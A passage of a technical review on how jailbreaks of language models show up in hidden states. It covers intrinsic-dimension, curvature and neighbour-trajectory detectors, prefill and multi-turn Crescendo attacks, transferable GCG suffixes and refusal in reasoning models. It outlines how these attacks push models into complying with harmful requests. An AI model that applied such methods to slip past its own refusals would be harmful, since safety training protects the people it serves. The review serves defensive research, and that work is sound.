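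$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_{i}\ln\left(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}\right)}$$

If three points have distance ratios of 1.5, 2 and 3, the logarithms are 0.41, 0.69 and 1.10, which add up to 2.20. The estimate is 3/2.20, or about 1.37. A real estimate needs far more points.

The formula works because the volume of a ball grows with the $d$-th power of its radius. In many dimensions, a slightly larger ball holds many more points, so the second neighbour is usually only a little further away than the first. In ten dimensions, the logarithm of the ratio averages 0.1, which corresponds to a second neighbour about 10% further away. The estimate assumes that the density of points is roughly constant around each point and its neighbours. Multiplying all distances by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged, so longer hidden states in later layers do not by themselves raise the estimate.

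### Tokens of one prompt, or last tokens of many

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cloud formed by the tokens of one prompt typically has a dimension of around 10. Studies that instead take the last token from each of many prompts find values around 40, probably because unrelated texts have less in common than the tokens of one text.

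Shuffling the tokens of each text raises the intrinsic dimension of the token cloud but lowers that of the last-token cloud. Readers therefore need to know which cloud the researchers measured to interpret a reported rise or fall in dimension.

Viswanathan and colleagues studied the token clouds of 2,244 texts from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, papers, code and other text. They ran the first 1,024 tokens of each text through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. Their estimator generalises the formula above to more distant neighbours. In all four models, dimension peaked in the early to middle layers. When they cut texts into blocks and shuffled them, the peak dimension was higher for smaller blocks.

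Dimension also rose with average surprisal, which measures how poorly the model predicts each token from the ones before it:

$$s(X)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the average surprisal is (0.69 + 2.30)/2 = 1.50. The correlation between surprisal and the logarithm of dimension was positive in all four models from the early layers on, although the models make their predictions only after the last layer.

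Viswanathan and colleagues explain the link through the model's uncertainty about the next token. If all probability distributions over $D$ words are equally likely, the expected entropy is

$$\langle S\rangle=\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{1}{k}-1$$

which is 1.93 for 10 words and 4.19 for 100. More room for the predictions to vary means more uncertainty on average. This is only a toy case, but in Llama the correlation between entropy and the logarithm of the dimension of the token scores was 0.6.

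### Detecting malicious prompts, or unusual text

The same researchers trained a logistic regression on the dimension at each layer of Llama to separate malicious from benign prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens. They compared it with a classifier trained on the average entropy of the predictions decoded from each layer, and with two published safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

| Dataset | Dimension | Entropy | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
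|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 96% | 64% | 58% |
| Jailbreak | 92% | 65% | 53% | 52% |
| Attack | 90% | 98% | 80% | 67% |

The comparison favours the first two columns because their classifiers were trained on part of each dataset and the safety classifiers were not. The benign half of the "Attack" dataset came from the Pile, so a classifier could do well there by telling instructions apart from ordinary documents.

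Differences in prompt length may also contribute to the accuracy. The researchers cut the Pile texts to equal length to avoid bias, but for these prompts they only restricted the range of lengths. When they tested shorter prompts in bands of 100 tokens, accuracy was 88% to 89% on "Attack" and 79% to 91% on "Malicious" up to 500 tokens, so length can't explain all of the accuracy on those two datasets. On "Jailbreak" it was only 59% to 68%. Short prompts make the estimate noisier, which may account for some of the drop.

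The model was probably the base version of Llama 3 8B, without chat training. If so, jailbreaks had no refusal training to bypass, and the classifier was detecting a kind of text rather than the effect of an attack.

Experiments with damaged text gave similar results. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered Wikipedia passages and measured the change in dimension in GPT-2, an early model with no refusal training. They replaced up to 30% of the tokens using HotFlip, a search for tokens that make the text as improbable as possible under the model. This raised the dimension more than putting random tokens in the same positions. Among the other alterations, random replacement raised it most. Average surprisal, which is higher for less probable text, was 3.9 for the original text, 8.5 with random tokens and 11.0 with HotFlip.

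A rise in dimension is therefore not specific to jailbreaks. It is also not just another measure of surprisal, because heavy typing errors raised surprisal to 7.2 but lowered the dimension in GPT-2's early layers. An unreadable suffix might well raise the dimension, while a fluent wrapper might not. The accuracy figures from Viswanathan and colleagues are not broken down by these two types of prompt.

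*What Intermediate Layers Know* complicates the link with uncertainty. It found that a prompt's average entropy barely separated harmful from benign prompts, but the trend in entropy from the first token to the last separated them much better, mainly in the middle layers. On harmful prompts, entropy tended to fall along the prompt in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma. Most of these harmful prompts were plain requests rather than attacks, and the Llama and Gemma models were base models, so this too is evidence about how kinds of text differ.

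### Curvature computed outside the attacked model

Local intrinsic dimension applies the same idea to the neighbourhood of one point. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers had often used it to detect adversarial inputs to machine learning models without fully explaining why it worked.

*CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines intrinsic dimension with a measure of curvature to detect adversarial prompts. Both measurements come from networks separate from the attacked model. RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, turns the words into vectors. A small convolutional network then learns to tell which of four benign datasets a prompt came from, and the detector uses that network's internal values. The results show that adversarial and benign prompts differ as texts, but they don't show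 how an attack changes the target's hidden states.

For dimension, the detector represents the whole prompt as one point and finds its $k$ nearest neighbours. With $m$ as the average distance to the first $k-1$ and $a_k$ as the distance to the last, the appendix gives

$$\mathrm{LID}=\frac{m}{a_k-m}$$

Distances of 2, 3 and 4 give 2.5/1.5, or about 1.7, while distances of 3.5, 3.7 and 4 give 3.6/0.4, or 9. The formula in the main text also multiplies by $k$, which hardly matters for comparing prompts. The average was 3.5 for benign prompts and 19.5 for adversarial ones. Dimensions calculated from the individual words of each prompt did not separate benign from adversarial prompts, and one such measure mostly tracked prompt length, with a correlation of 0.92.

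The curvature measure takes the vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ of two consecutive words and the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\mathrm{TextCurv}=\frac{\theta}{1/\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert+1/\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Two perpendicular vectors of length 2 have a TextCurv of 1.57, and doubling both lengths doubles it. Ordinary curvature is the change in a path's direction per unit of distance, so enlarging a path lowers it. Ordinary curvature also uses the angle between successive steps, while TextCurv uses the angle between the position vectors. For example, the points (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1) lie on a straight line, which has no curvature, but the angles between their vectors are not zero. TextCurv is better understood as a measure of how much neighbouring words differ, weighted by the length of their vectors.

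In the first layer of the convolutional network, it averaged 0.63 for benign prompts and 0.88 for adversarial ones, which is about 40% higher. In the RoBERTa vectors alone, the adversarial average was only about 10% higher (5.42 against 4.91), so the convolutional network, which was trained on benign datasets, creates much of the difference.

The detector's accuracy was high for both suffixes and readable attacks:

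| Attack | Form | Attacks detected | Benign prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Suffix | 100% | 98.4% |
| AmpleGCG | Suffix | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| DAN | Readable | 100% | 98.4% |
| PAIR | Readable | 100% | 97.3% |
| AutoDAN | Readable | 100% | 97.3% |
| Persuasion | Readable | 100% | 95.2% |

Intrinsic dimension alone classified 95.8% of the main test set correctly, compared with about 78% for curvature from one layer. The GCG result is less impressive because all 349 GCG prompts shared one suffix. The final classifier also learned from adversarial examples, and detection fell to 84% and 90% when Yung and colleagues replaced it with two methods that learn only from benign prompts.

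Other results suggest that the detector responds largely to unfamiliar text. It flagged 99.3% of adversarial prompts in nine other languages, but the benign prompts in that test were in English, so the detector could have separated the two groups by language alone. It also flagged 98.7% of adversarial prompts after GPT-4o had reordered the words in every sentence, although Yung and colleagues acknowledge that the reordering may have stopped the attacks from working. However, the detector accepted 94% of benign prompts from two datasets absent from its training data, so unfamiliarity does not fully explain its behaviour.

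*Curved Inference* (2025) measures curvature in a model's residual stream, using three neighbouring points at a time. But it collected no data on the model's behaviour, so it cannot show whether the curvature is related to refusal.

### Changing neighbours from layer to layer

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, do use the attacked model. They store the last-token states of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts at every layer. For a new prompt, they rank all 1,600 by distance from its state, separately at each layer. If $b_j$ is the $j$-th nearest benign reference and $m_1$ the nearest malicious one, they compute

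$$\delta^{(l)}=\mathrm{rank}_l(b_1)-\mathrm{rank}_l(m_1),\qquad r^{(l)}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{rank}_l(b_j)$$

A negative $\delta$ means the nearest reference is benign. The second number, $r$, is the average rank of the $k$ nearest benign references. This toy example has three benign (B) and three malicious (M) references, and $k$ = 2.

| Layer | References, nearest first | $\delta$ | $r$ |
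|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | B B M B M M | −2 | 1.5 |
| 18 | M M B M B B | +2 | 4 |
| 28 | B M B B M M | −1 | 2 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the hidden states of jailbreak prompts can cross repeatedly between benign and malicious neighbours, for example by starting near benign ones, moving to malicious ones and returning. They call this "bumping". In their AutoDAN example, prompts are closest to malicious references around layers 16 to 20 and drift towards benign ones after about layer 22. They suggest that the harmful request and the wrapper have opposing effects, and that which effect is stronger depends on the layer.

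That is plausible, but the evidence is a box plot of $\delta$ across prompts at each layer. It does not track individual prompts across layers, so it cannot show how many cross repeatedly.

The detector learns what the list of $r$ values across the layers, with $k$ = 10, normally looks like for benign prompts, and it flags any prompt whose list is unusual. It doesn't check for crossings. A prompt that stays among malicious neighbours throughout is also flagged, so good detection is not evidence for bumping.

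Zhang and colleagues tested ten attacks and compared their method with HiddenDetect, a detector that measures the cosine between the last-token state and a refusal vector. The table gives the AUC. The "persuasion" attack argues for the request in readable text.

| Model | GCG, path | GCG, refusal vector | Persuasion, path | Persuasion, refusal vector | All ten, path | All ten, refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
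| Llama-2 7B | 0.929 | 0.786 | 0.944 | 0.432 | 0.940 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.981 | 0.610 | 0.891 | 0.811 | 0.944 | 0.584 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.976 | 0.990 | 0.924 | 0.815 | 0.953 | 0.789 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.895 | 0.836 | 0.923 | 0.895 |

The path method is much more consistent across attacks and models than HiddenDetect's refusal vector, although the two do about equally well against GCG in Mistral and Vicuna. HiddenDetect also does not test the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues selected by intervention, and its cosine can fall for reasons unrelated to refusal.

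A detector with an AUC near 0.94 can still miss many attacks when false alarms must be rare. In a test on GCG, the path method caught 93% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. HiddenDetect caught 83%, 52% and 3% at the same rates.

In a related test, only 2% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history, triggered false alarms. But Zhang and colleagues used only questions that the model did not refuse, which removed the hardest cases, and a quarter of the benign references came from the same collection as these questions.

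AdvBench supplied some of the malicious references as well as the requests behind the jailbreaks, although the paper says that using separate datasets for references and tests rules out leakage. This overlap probably explains little of the result, since a set of references without AdvBench reached an AUC of 0.929 in Llama-2. The average AUC across nine combinations of reference datasets was 0.880.

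It is less clear how much the path itself contributes. In both Llama models, the deeper half of the layers worked better than the shallower half, and all layers together worked best. Comparing the full list of ranks with the ranks at one well-chosen layer would show whether the advantage comes from following the path or from using neighbours alone.

### Compared with a single projection

Neighbours can reveal groupings that a difference in means misses. Suppose harmless states lie at 0 and 10 on a line and harmful ones at 5. Both groups have a mean of 5, but a state's nearest neighbour still shows which group it belongs to. Ranks also put every layer on the same scale, whereas projections tend to grow with the length of the hidden states.

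Ranks depend on distance in the full space, so a story wrapper could change a prompt's neighbours without affecting refusal. The detection tests do not include harmless requests in the same wrappers. Like the cluster probe, ranks can also place a state in the benign group even when it is far from every reference.

Neither the intrinsic dimension of a token cloud nor its persistence barcode changes when every point shifts by the same vector, even if that shift removes the whole refusal component. A change in dimension also doesn't show whether the states moved towards refusal or away from it.

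Researchers can add or remove a refusal direction inside a model and count the refusals that follow. Neither Viswanathan and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues made a comparable change, so a prompt's dimension or neighbours may help identify an attack without affecting how the attack works.

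## How the shift develops during a reply and over a conversation

Most of the measurements so far come from the prompt, before the model has written anything. But a language model writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ of $m$ tokens,

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}p(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model opens its reply to a prompt with an apology 70% of the time and with an agreeable phrase 30% of the time, and that a harmful answer follows 10% of the apologies and 90% of the agreeable openings. The overall chance of a harmful answer is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34%. The last-token state is the same whichever opening the model writes, so the best prediction from it is 34%. Once the model has written the opening, the chance is either 10% or 90%. Some replies change course even later, like the AutoDAN reply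 in *JailbreakScope* that began with an apology and then answered the request.

### Forcing the opening words

In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon made Qwen 2.5 1.5B begin its replies with a short agreeable phrase, and its refusal rate on 100 harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. The phrase comes after the prompt, so it doesn't change the hidden state at the prompt's last token.

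When the attack is weaker, the hidden state at the end of the prompt still partly predicts whether the model will refuse. With a less forceful opening, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29. A harmfulness probe at the last prompt token predicted which requests it would refuse with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer.

Kwon added a harmfulness direction to the hidden states at different positions in the reply to find out where the attack takes effect. Adding it to the first half restored refusal on 42% of requests, about as many as adding it to the whole reply (41%). Adding it to the second half restored refusal on 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only at the start restored refusal on 9%.

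However, the "first half" is only the forced phrase and about seven more tokens, because the experiment covered only the first 18 tokens that the model wrote itself. The direction also had almost no effect (3% at most) unless the edit included the forced phrase. The random control was noisy too, with random directions of the same length restoring 14% on average but between 0% and 60% individually.

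A second edit worked better. Kwon averaged the hidden states early in the reply, once when the model was refusing and once under attack, and took the difference:

$$\mathbf{d}=\bar h_{\mathrm{refusing}}-\bar h_{\mathrm{attacked}}$$

The difference came from 260 requests, and the test used 100 others. The table gives the share of attacked requests that the model refused after the edit.

| Where $\mathbf{d}$ was added | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Phi-3 3.8B |
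|---|---|---|
| Start of the reply only | 13% | 4% |
| First half | 74% | 69% |
| Whole reply | 78% | 71% |
| Random vector of equal length | 0% | 2% |

In Qwen, the same edit does more than insert an apology, since it raised refusals of benign requests only from 12% to 18%. The model was writing an apology in the refusing runs, so $\mathbf{d}$ might have only pushed it to write apologetic words. A phrase-matching judge would then have counted many more of the replies to benign requests as refusals.

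### What this means for single-direction measures

Kwon argues that this transfer succeeds because it uses the model's full refusing state and not a single direction, but $\mathbf{d}$ in the formula is also a single vector. The more important difference is probably that the harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless prompts, while $\mathbf{d}$ separates refusing from complying with the same kind of prompt. A projection onto the harmfulness direction can easily miss a change along $\mathbf{d}$.

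Another problem with projections taken during the reply is that they depend heavily on the words at the position where they are measured, as Kwon showed with harmless openings. At the start of the reply, the projection onto the harmfulness direction was 2.80 without an attack and 0.22 with the forced agreeable phrase. It was even lower with the harmless openings, at −0.11 when the forced opening promised a poem and −0.82 when it introduced a fun fact. The drop under attack is therefore not enough to show that the attack removed the harm signal.

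The model rarely refused after any of the openings, so refusal rates did not distinguish these cases either. The content of the replies did, since none contained harmful instructions after the poem opening, compared with 47% under the attack. A projection during a reply is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison in which the model has written the same words, or at least similar ones.

The attack may work without suppressing refusal. When Kwon blocked attention from the early reply to the forced phrase, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. When the same amount of attention was removed from other tokens, the refusal rate was 1%. In the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, blocking attention to the phrase also had a large effect, cutting harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. Much of the phrase's influence therefore seems to come from the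 ordinary tendency to continue a text in the way it began.

### Recognition after the reply has begun

In a prefill attack, the model has usually detected the harm before it starts to reply. Researchers at Anthropic studied a different case in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which estimate how features inside a model contribute to a particular output word. The prompt was a request for instructions to make a bomb, with the word "bomb" disguised so that the model had to assemble it. The model wrote the word piece by piece without first forming the concept of a bomb, then began to answer, and refused only when it reached a new sentence.

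According to the summary by Chen and Lindsey (2025) in *Circuits Updates*, the model began to comply because it represented the request as being about a bomb, but not as being about making one. Once it had started a sentence, the need for grammatical coherence also pushed it to continue. A harmfulness reading at the last prompt token could not have detected the link to making a bomb, because the model had not yet formed it.

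Chen and Lindsey also examined a failed jailbreak that spelled out "bomb" in separate letters. The graph contained no features that seemed specific to making bombs, which suggested that the verb in the request had little influence on the refusal. When they replaced "make" with "detect", the model still refused, and wrongly described the harmless question as a request to create explosives. After they strongly suppressed the refusal features, the sentence continued with "bomb detection" instead. So the opening words of a refusal can also constrain what follows.

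These are detailed studies of a few prompts, and Chen and Lindsey present theirs as preliminary. The graph also did not show what triggered the refusal, because most of the influence traced back to parts of the computation that the method does not capture.

### Does the separation fade as the reply grows?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Align in Depth* that a harmful reply becomes harder to recognise as it gets longer, even though the model can read what it has written. They tested Llama 3 8B with CodeAttack's programming disguise and two other attacks: DRA, which has the model reconstruct a disguised request, and FLRT, which searches for long adversarial prompts. For comparison, they rewrote each harmful request as a benign one and gave it the same disguise.

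The first linear probes, trained at the last prompt token, were nearly perfect on plain requests and around 80% accurate on requests disguised by DRA or CodeAttack. This test on disguised requests is much better than comparing them with plain harmless ones, because the probe cannot succeed by detecting the disguise. The 80% accuracy suggests that some of the harm signal remains even when the request is hidden in code.

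Zhang and colleagues then trained a separate probe for every layer and every token position in the reply, using harmful and benign replies to the disguised prompts. They measured separation by the probe's accuracy on new replies. The early tokens often contain little harmful information. Under CodeAttack, for example, the model repeats the programming task for almost 190 tokens before the harmful content starts. After that point, the probes became less accurate.

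Zhang and colleagues interpret the decline as a loss of awareness that the content is harmful. The decline could also occur because replies become more varied as they get longer. A probe for token 200 is applied to sentences at very different stages, which could lower its accuracy even if each state contained a clear sign of harm. The response-side readings in *HARC* did distinguish jailbroken replies from benign ones.

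Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B prewritten harmful replies and measured the probability it assigned to each token. The first token was by far the least probable. From the second to the eighth, the chat model assigned the harmful text about the same probability as the base model did, and sometimes a higher one. Safety training had therefore done little to make the model less likely to continue a harmful reply that had already begun.

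### Training the model to change course

As a defence, Zhang and colleagues propose training the model to switch to a safe answer after it has begun a harmful one. Each training example joins a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and the continuation of a safe answer. The safe answer responds to a benign version of the request, so the model learns to give relevant information and not just to refuse.

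Training adjusts layers 21 to 30 to reduce the loss

$$L=-\alpha\cos\big(h_{\mathrm{ctx}},\,s_{\mathrm{ctx}}-b_{\mathrm{ctx}}\big)-\beta\cos\big(h_{\mathrm{ans}},\,s_{\mathrm{ans}}-b_{\mathrm{ans}}\big)$$

Here $h$ is the state in the model under training, and $s$ and $b$ are the original model's states in a safe conversation and in the mixed one. The label "ctx" marks the last few tokens of the harmful beginning, and "ans" marks the safe continuation. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two terms. A further term keeps the states in benign conversations close to their original values.

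Suppose the safe state is $s$ = (1, 3) and the harmful state is $b$ = (4, −1). The target direction is then $s - b$ = (−3, 4). The cosine with this target is −0.78 for the harmful state and 0.57 for the safe state, but a state at (−3, 4) would score 1. Training can therefore push states beyond those of any real safe conversation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be why about 0.5% of replies contained nonsense.

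The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. Circuit breakers are an earlier defence that trains a model so that its representations of harmful content are at right angles to those of the original model.

| Attack | No defence | Circuit breakers | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 89.8% | 45.2% | 0% |
| DRA | 93.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 30.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| FLRT | 94.6% | 81.0% | 6.0% |

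The new defence also slightly lowered refusals of harmless questions that sound alarming, from 11.9% to 10.1%, whereas circuit breakers raised them to 53.7%.

The probes separated harmful from benign replies better in the defended model, as expected, because training had pushed their hidden states apart. The versions in which Zhang and colleagues left out part of the loss are more informative. Without the term for the harmful beginning, CodeAttack succeeded 86% of the time. Without the term for the safe continuation, CodeAttack succeeded 30% of the time and FLRT succeeded 92% of the time. Separation was also worse in both versions. Resistance and separation therefore changed together here, although training may improve each of them independently.

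### Attacks spread over several turns

The context that influences a reply can also build up over a conversation. The Crescendo attack starts with innocent questions and moves towards a harmful request by referring to the model's own answers. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in automated tests with ten harmful goals, Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time against Llama 3 8B and 54.2% against a version with circuit breakers. Single-turn attacks not used in that version's training had succeeded against it only 3.8% of the time on average.

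For the hidden-state analysis, they took five successful conversations and kept the final harmful reply fixed. They ran it through the model with only the last question before it, then with the last two turns, and so on up to the full conversation. At each step, a probe labelled every token of the reply as harmful or benign. With $T$ as the set of reply tokens and $c_t^{(k)}$ as 1 if the probe labels token $t$ as harmful when the input contains $k$ turns, the measure is

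$$F_k=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}c_t^{(k)}$$

If the probe labels 150 of a reply's 200 tokens as harmful with one turn of conversation and 40 with four turns, the share falls from 75% to 20%. The reply's wording is the same in both cases, so the earlier conversation must cause the difference. Keeping the wording fixed avoids the problem seen with Kwon's harmless openings.

The share generally fell as Bullwinkel and colleagues added turns, usually dropping sharply from one turn to two. When they replaced the conversation with a direct harmful request, the share rose in all five cases. Blocking the influence of the model's earlier replies also raised it in some cases but made little difference in others. Putting the whole history into a single user message gave almost the same readings as the real conversation, so it does not seem to matter whether the model's earlier answers are presented as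 its own.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each turn keeps the model in a "benign" region, so that it doesn't refuse. The readings fit this explanation, but they could also reflect the format, because the probes were trained only on single-turn examples and might classify any long conversation as benign. Placing an innocent conversation of similar length before the same harmful reply would have helped test this. The probes' accuracy of 99.7% and 99.9% is weak evidence that they are reliable, because the researchers split the data by token, so tokens from one reply could appear in both the training and the test set. Since all five attacks succeeded, the analysis cannot show whether failed conversations produce the same fall.

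### Refusal during written reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they reply, which leaves far more room for the outcome to change after the prompt. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured how much the outcome depends on the chain of thought. They gave 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts to four models, generated five chains of thought for each prompt and sampled five replies from each chain. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT.

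If two replies from one reasoning chain score 0 and two from another score 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.4 across all four replies but 0 within each chain, so the chain would account for all the variation. In all four models, the average standard deviation was substantially lower among replies from the same chain. In GPT-OSS 20B it was only 0.003, so the reasoning almost entirely determined whether the model refused. However, GPT-OSS refused most prompts, which left little variation to explain.

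Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point at which the outcome becomes fixed, using 32 prompts for which different chains led to opposite results. They cut each chain after every sentence and had the model continue from there ten times. In GPT-OSS, the outcome became certain gradually. In a Llama 8B model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence was often enough. For one request about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 continuations of chains in which it began by noting that "someone is asking me" for help. Chains that began with the model "trying to figure out" how a person might do it scored 0.87 to 0.98 for compliance, but another opening with "trying to figure out" scored only 0.18, so the phrase does not reliably predict compliance. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

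A reading at the end of the prompt cannot distinguish between these chains. Removing a refusal direction worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, followed the hidden states themselves. They trained a probe on 256 examples to predict refusal from the final token's state, then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning. In models with poor safety records, the predicted probability of refusal rose and stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped abruptly at the fixed tokens that close it. Yin and colleagues call this a "refusal cliff" and measure it as

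$$\mathrm{MS}=I-I'$$

where $I$ is the high level during the reasoning and $I'$ is the level at the end. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a score of 0.7. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen 3's reasoning version, had little or no cliff.

The cliff appears to have specific causes. Yin and colleagues found a small set of attention heads whose output lowered the refusal score at the closing tokens. Suppressing 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%. Without suppression, two of the models had a rate of about 32% on one set of plain harmful requests. Cutting the reasoning short also reduced the cliff and led to more refusals. The cliff can occur without an adversarial prompt, so finding one during an attack would not by itself show that the attack caused it.

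Yin and colleagues interpret the high probe scores during the reasoning as an intention to refuse, which the model then suppresses. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who studied the same two DeepSeek-trained models. If the first sentence has already committed the model to comply, the later reasoning should not contain a strong intention to refuse. The probe may instead have detected that the topic was harmful, because its training examples were refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones. It was also trained only on final tokens. The two studies also used different prompts, since Yamaguchi and colleagues selected those with unstable outcomes. Running the probe on reasoning chains that share a prompt but have opposite outcomes would help settle the question. If the score is equally high in both until the closing tokens, it probably shows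 that the model recognized harm, not that it decided to refuse.

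## Whether the size of the shift predicts a successful attack

A reply can change course after it has begun, so no measurement at the end of the prompt can predict every outcome, though it might still give a good estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed. A proper test needs prompts that weren't used to fit the measure and a baseline that doesn't use hidden states. For example, if 90 of 100 attacks fail, always predicting failure is right 90% of the time, so a probe with 90% accuracy is no better than that baseline. The main studies only partly meet these requirements.

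### A regression on transferred suffixes

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues studied why a suffix optimised for one harmful request often works on others. They tested each of a model's 10,000 suffixes on the 99 requests that suffix had not been optimised for, giving 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. A language model judged the replies, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of the judgements agreed with 98.65% of them.

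Their regression estimates the probability $P_{ij}$ that suffix $j$ jailbreaks request $i$:

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1 s_i+\beta_2\,\mathrm{push}_{ij}+\beta_3\,\mathrm{orth}_{ij}+\dots+u_i+v_j$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero at a probability of 50% and negative below it. On the right, $s_i$ is refusal connectivity, the researchers' term for the projection of the plain request onto the refusal direction. The next two terms are the suffix push and the orthogonal shift. The dots stand for products of these features, most of which had smaller effects. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1, so its coefficient is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

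The last two terms, $u_i$ and $v_j$, are random effects. They give each request and each suffix its own baseline, and suffixes that came from the same request also share a baseline. These terms are needed because the pairs are far from independent. Some requests can be jailbroken with many suffixes, and some suffixes work on many requests. Refusal connectivity has only 100 different values per model, one for each request, but each value appears in 9,900 pairs. Suppose one request is easy to jailbreak because its topic is mild, and it also happens to have a low projection. An ordinary regression would treat its thousands of successes as separate pieces of evidence that a low projection helps, whereas a regression with random effects treats them as roughly one piece.

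The researchers first tested whether suffixes transfer better between requests with similar meanings. They measured similarity as the cosine between the two requests' vectors, which came either from the model itself or from a separate network. Similarity had a positive and statistically significant effect in all four models, but with 990,000 pairs even a tiny effect can be significant. The marginal $R^2$, the share of variation that the measured features account for, ranged from 0.000 to 0.048. The conditional $R^2$, which also counts the random effects, ranged from 0.61 to 0.79. Success therefore depended much more on the particular request and suffix than on how similar the two requests were.

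### Push, starting point and orthogonal shift

The table gives the coefficients for the other features, first in separate regressions and then in a combined one.

| Feature | Regression | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | Separate | 0.31 | −1.54 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Refusal connectivity | Combined | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
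| Suffix push | Separate | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Suffix push | Combined | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | Separate | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | Combined | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Marginal $R^2$ | Combined | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

Suffixes with a larger push succeed more often in every model, whether or not the regression includes the other features. In Qwen, one extra standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by $e^{3.05}\approx 21$. For a typical request and a suffix with average values of the other features, the chance of success rises from 2.9% to 39%. The same increase nearly triples the odds in Llama 3.2, but the chance rises only from 0.14% to 0.41%, so a suffix with a large push still almost always fails.

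Refusal connectivity by itself has a significant effect only in Vicuna, but in the combined regression it lowers the chance of success in every model except Llama 3.2, where the effect is not significant. This makes sense because push measures only how far the state moved, and the combined regression compares requests that received equal pushes. Among those, a request that started closer to refusal also ends closer to it. For example, if two requests start with projections of 6 and 4 and both receive a push of 3, they end at 3 and 1.

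The orthogonal shift looks important by itself, but in the combined regression its coefficient is small and differs in sign between models. Suffixes that move the state far along the refusal direction probably tend to move it far in other directions too, so a regression that omits push attributes some of push's effect to the orthogonal shift.

The $R^2$ values describe how well the features account for the same outcomes the researchers used to fit the regression, so a value of 0.69 does not measure accuracy on new prompts. A natural test would hold out a fifth of the requests and compare push with a simple baseline, which is how often each suffix worked on the remaining requests. That baseline needs no access to the model's hidden states, and it could be hard to beat because some suffixes work on many requests.

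### The same attack under different system prompts

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attacked prompt fixed and changed only the system prompt. They tested the model's default condition and five system prompts that each described a personality, such as conscientious or agreeable. They ran three attacks on 50 harmful requests in seven models, at a temperature of zero so that sampling could not affect the results.

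None of the system prompts mentioned jailbreaks, and without an attack the models answered none of the harmful requests under any of them. But the system prompt sometimes changed how well an attack worked. One attack, LAA, optimises a suffix using the model's token probabilities. Its success rate on Llama-2 7B rose from 2% by default to 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. By contrast, an agreeable personality lowered AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. No personality was safer in general, and the conscientious one did not change AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-2 7B.

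To see whether hidden states reflect these changes, Park and colleagues took the last-token states for LAA on Llama-2 13B. Six system prompts and 50 requests give 300 examples, and the reported success rates imply that 56 of them were successes. They trained a linear probe to separate successes from failures and measured its AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections), which is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and three failures score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, five of the six success-failure pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

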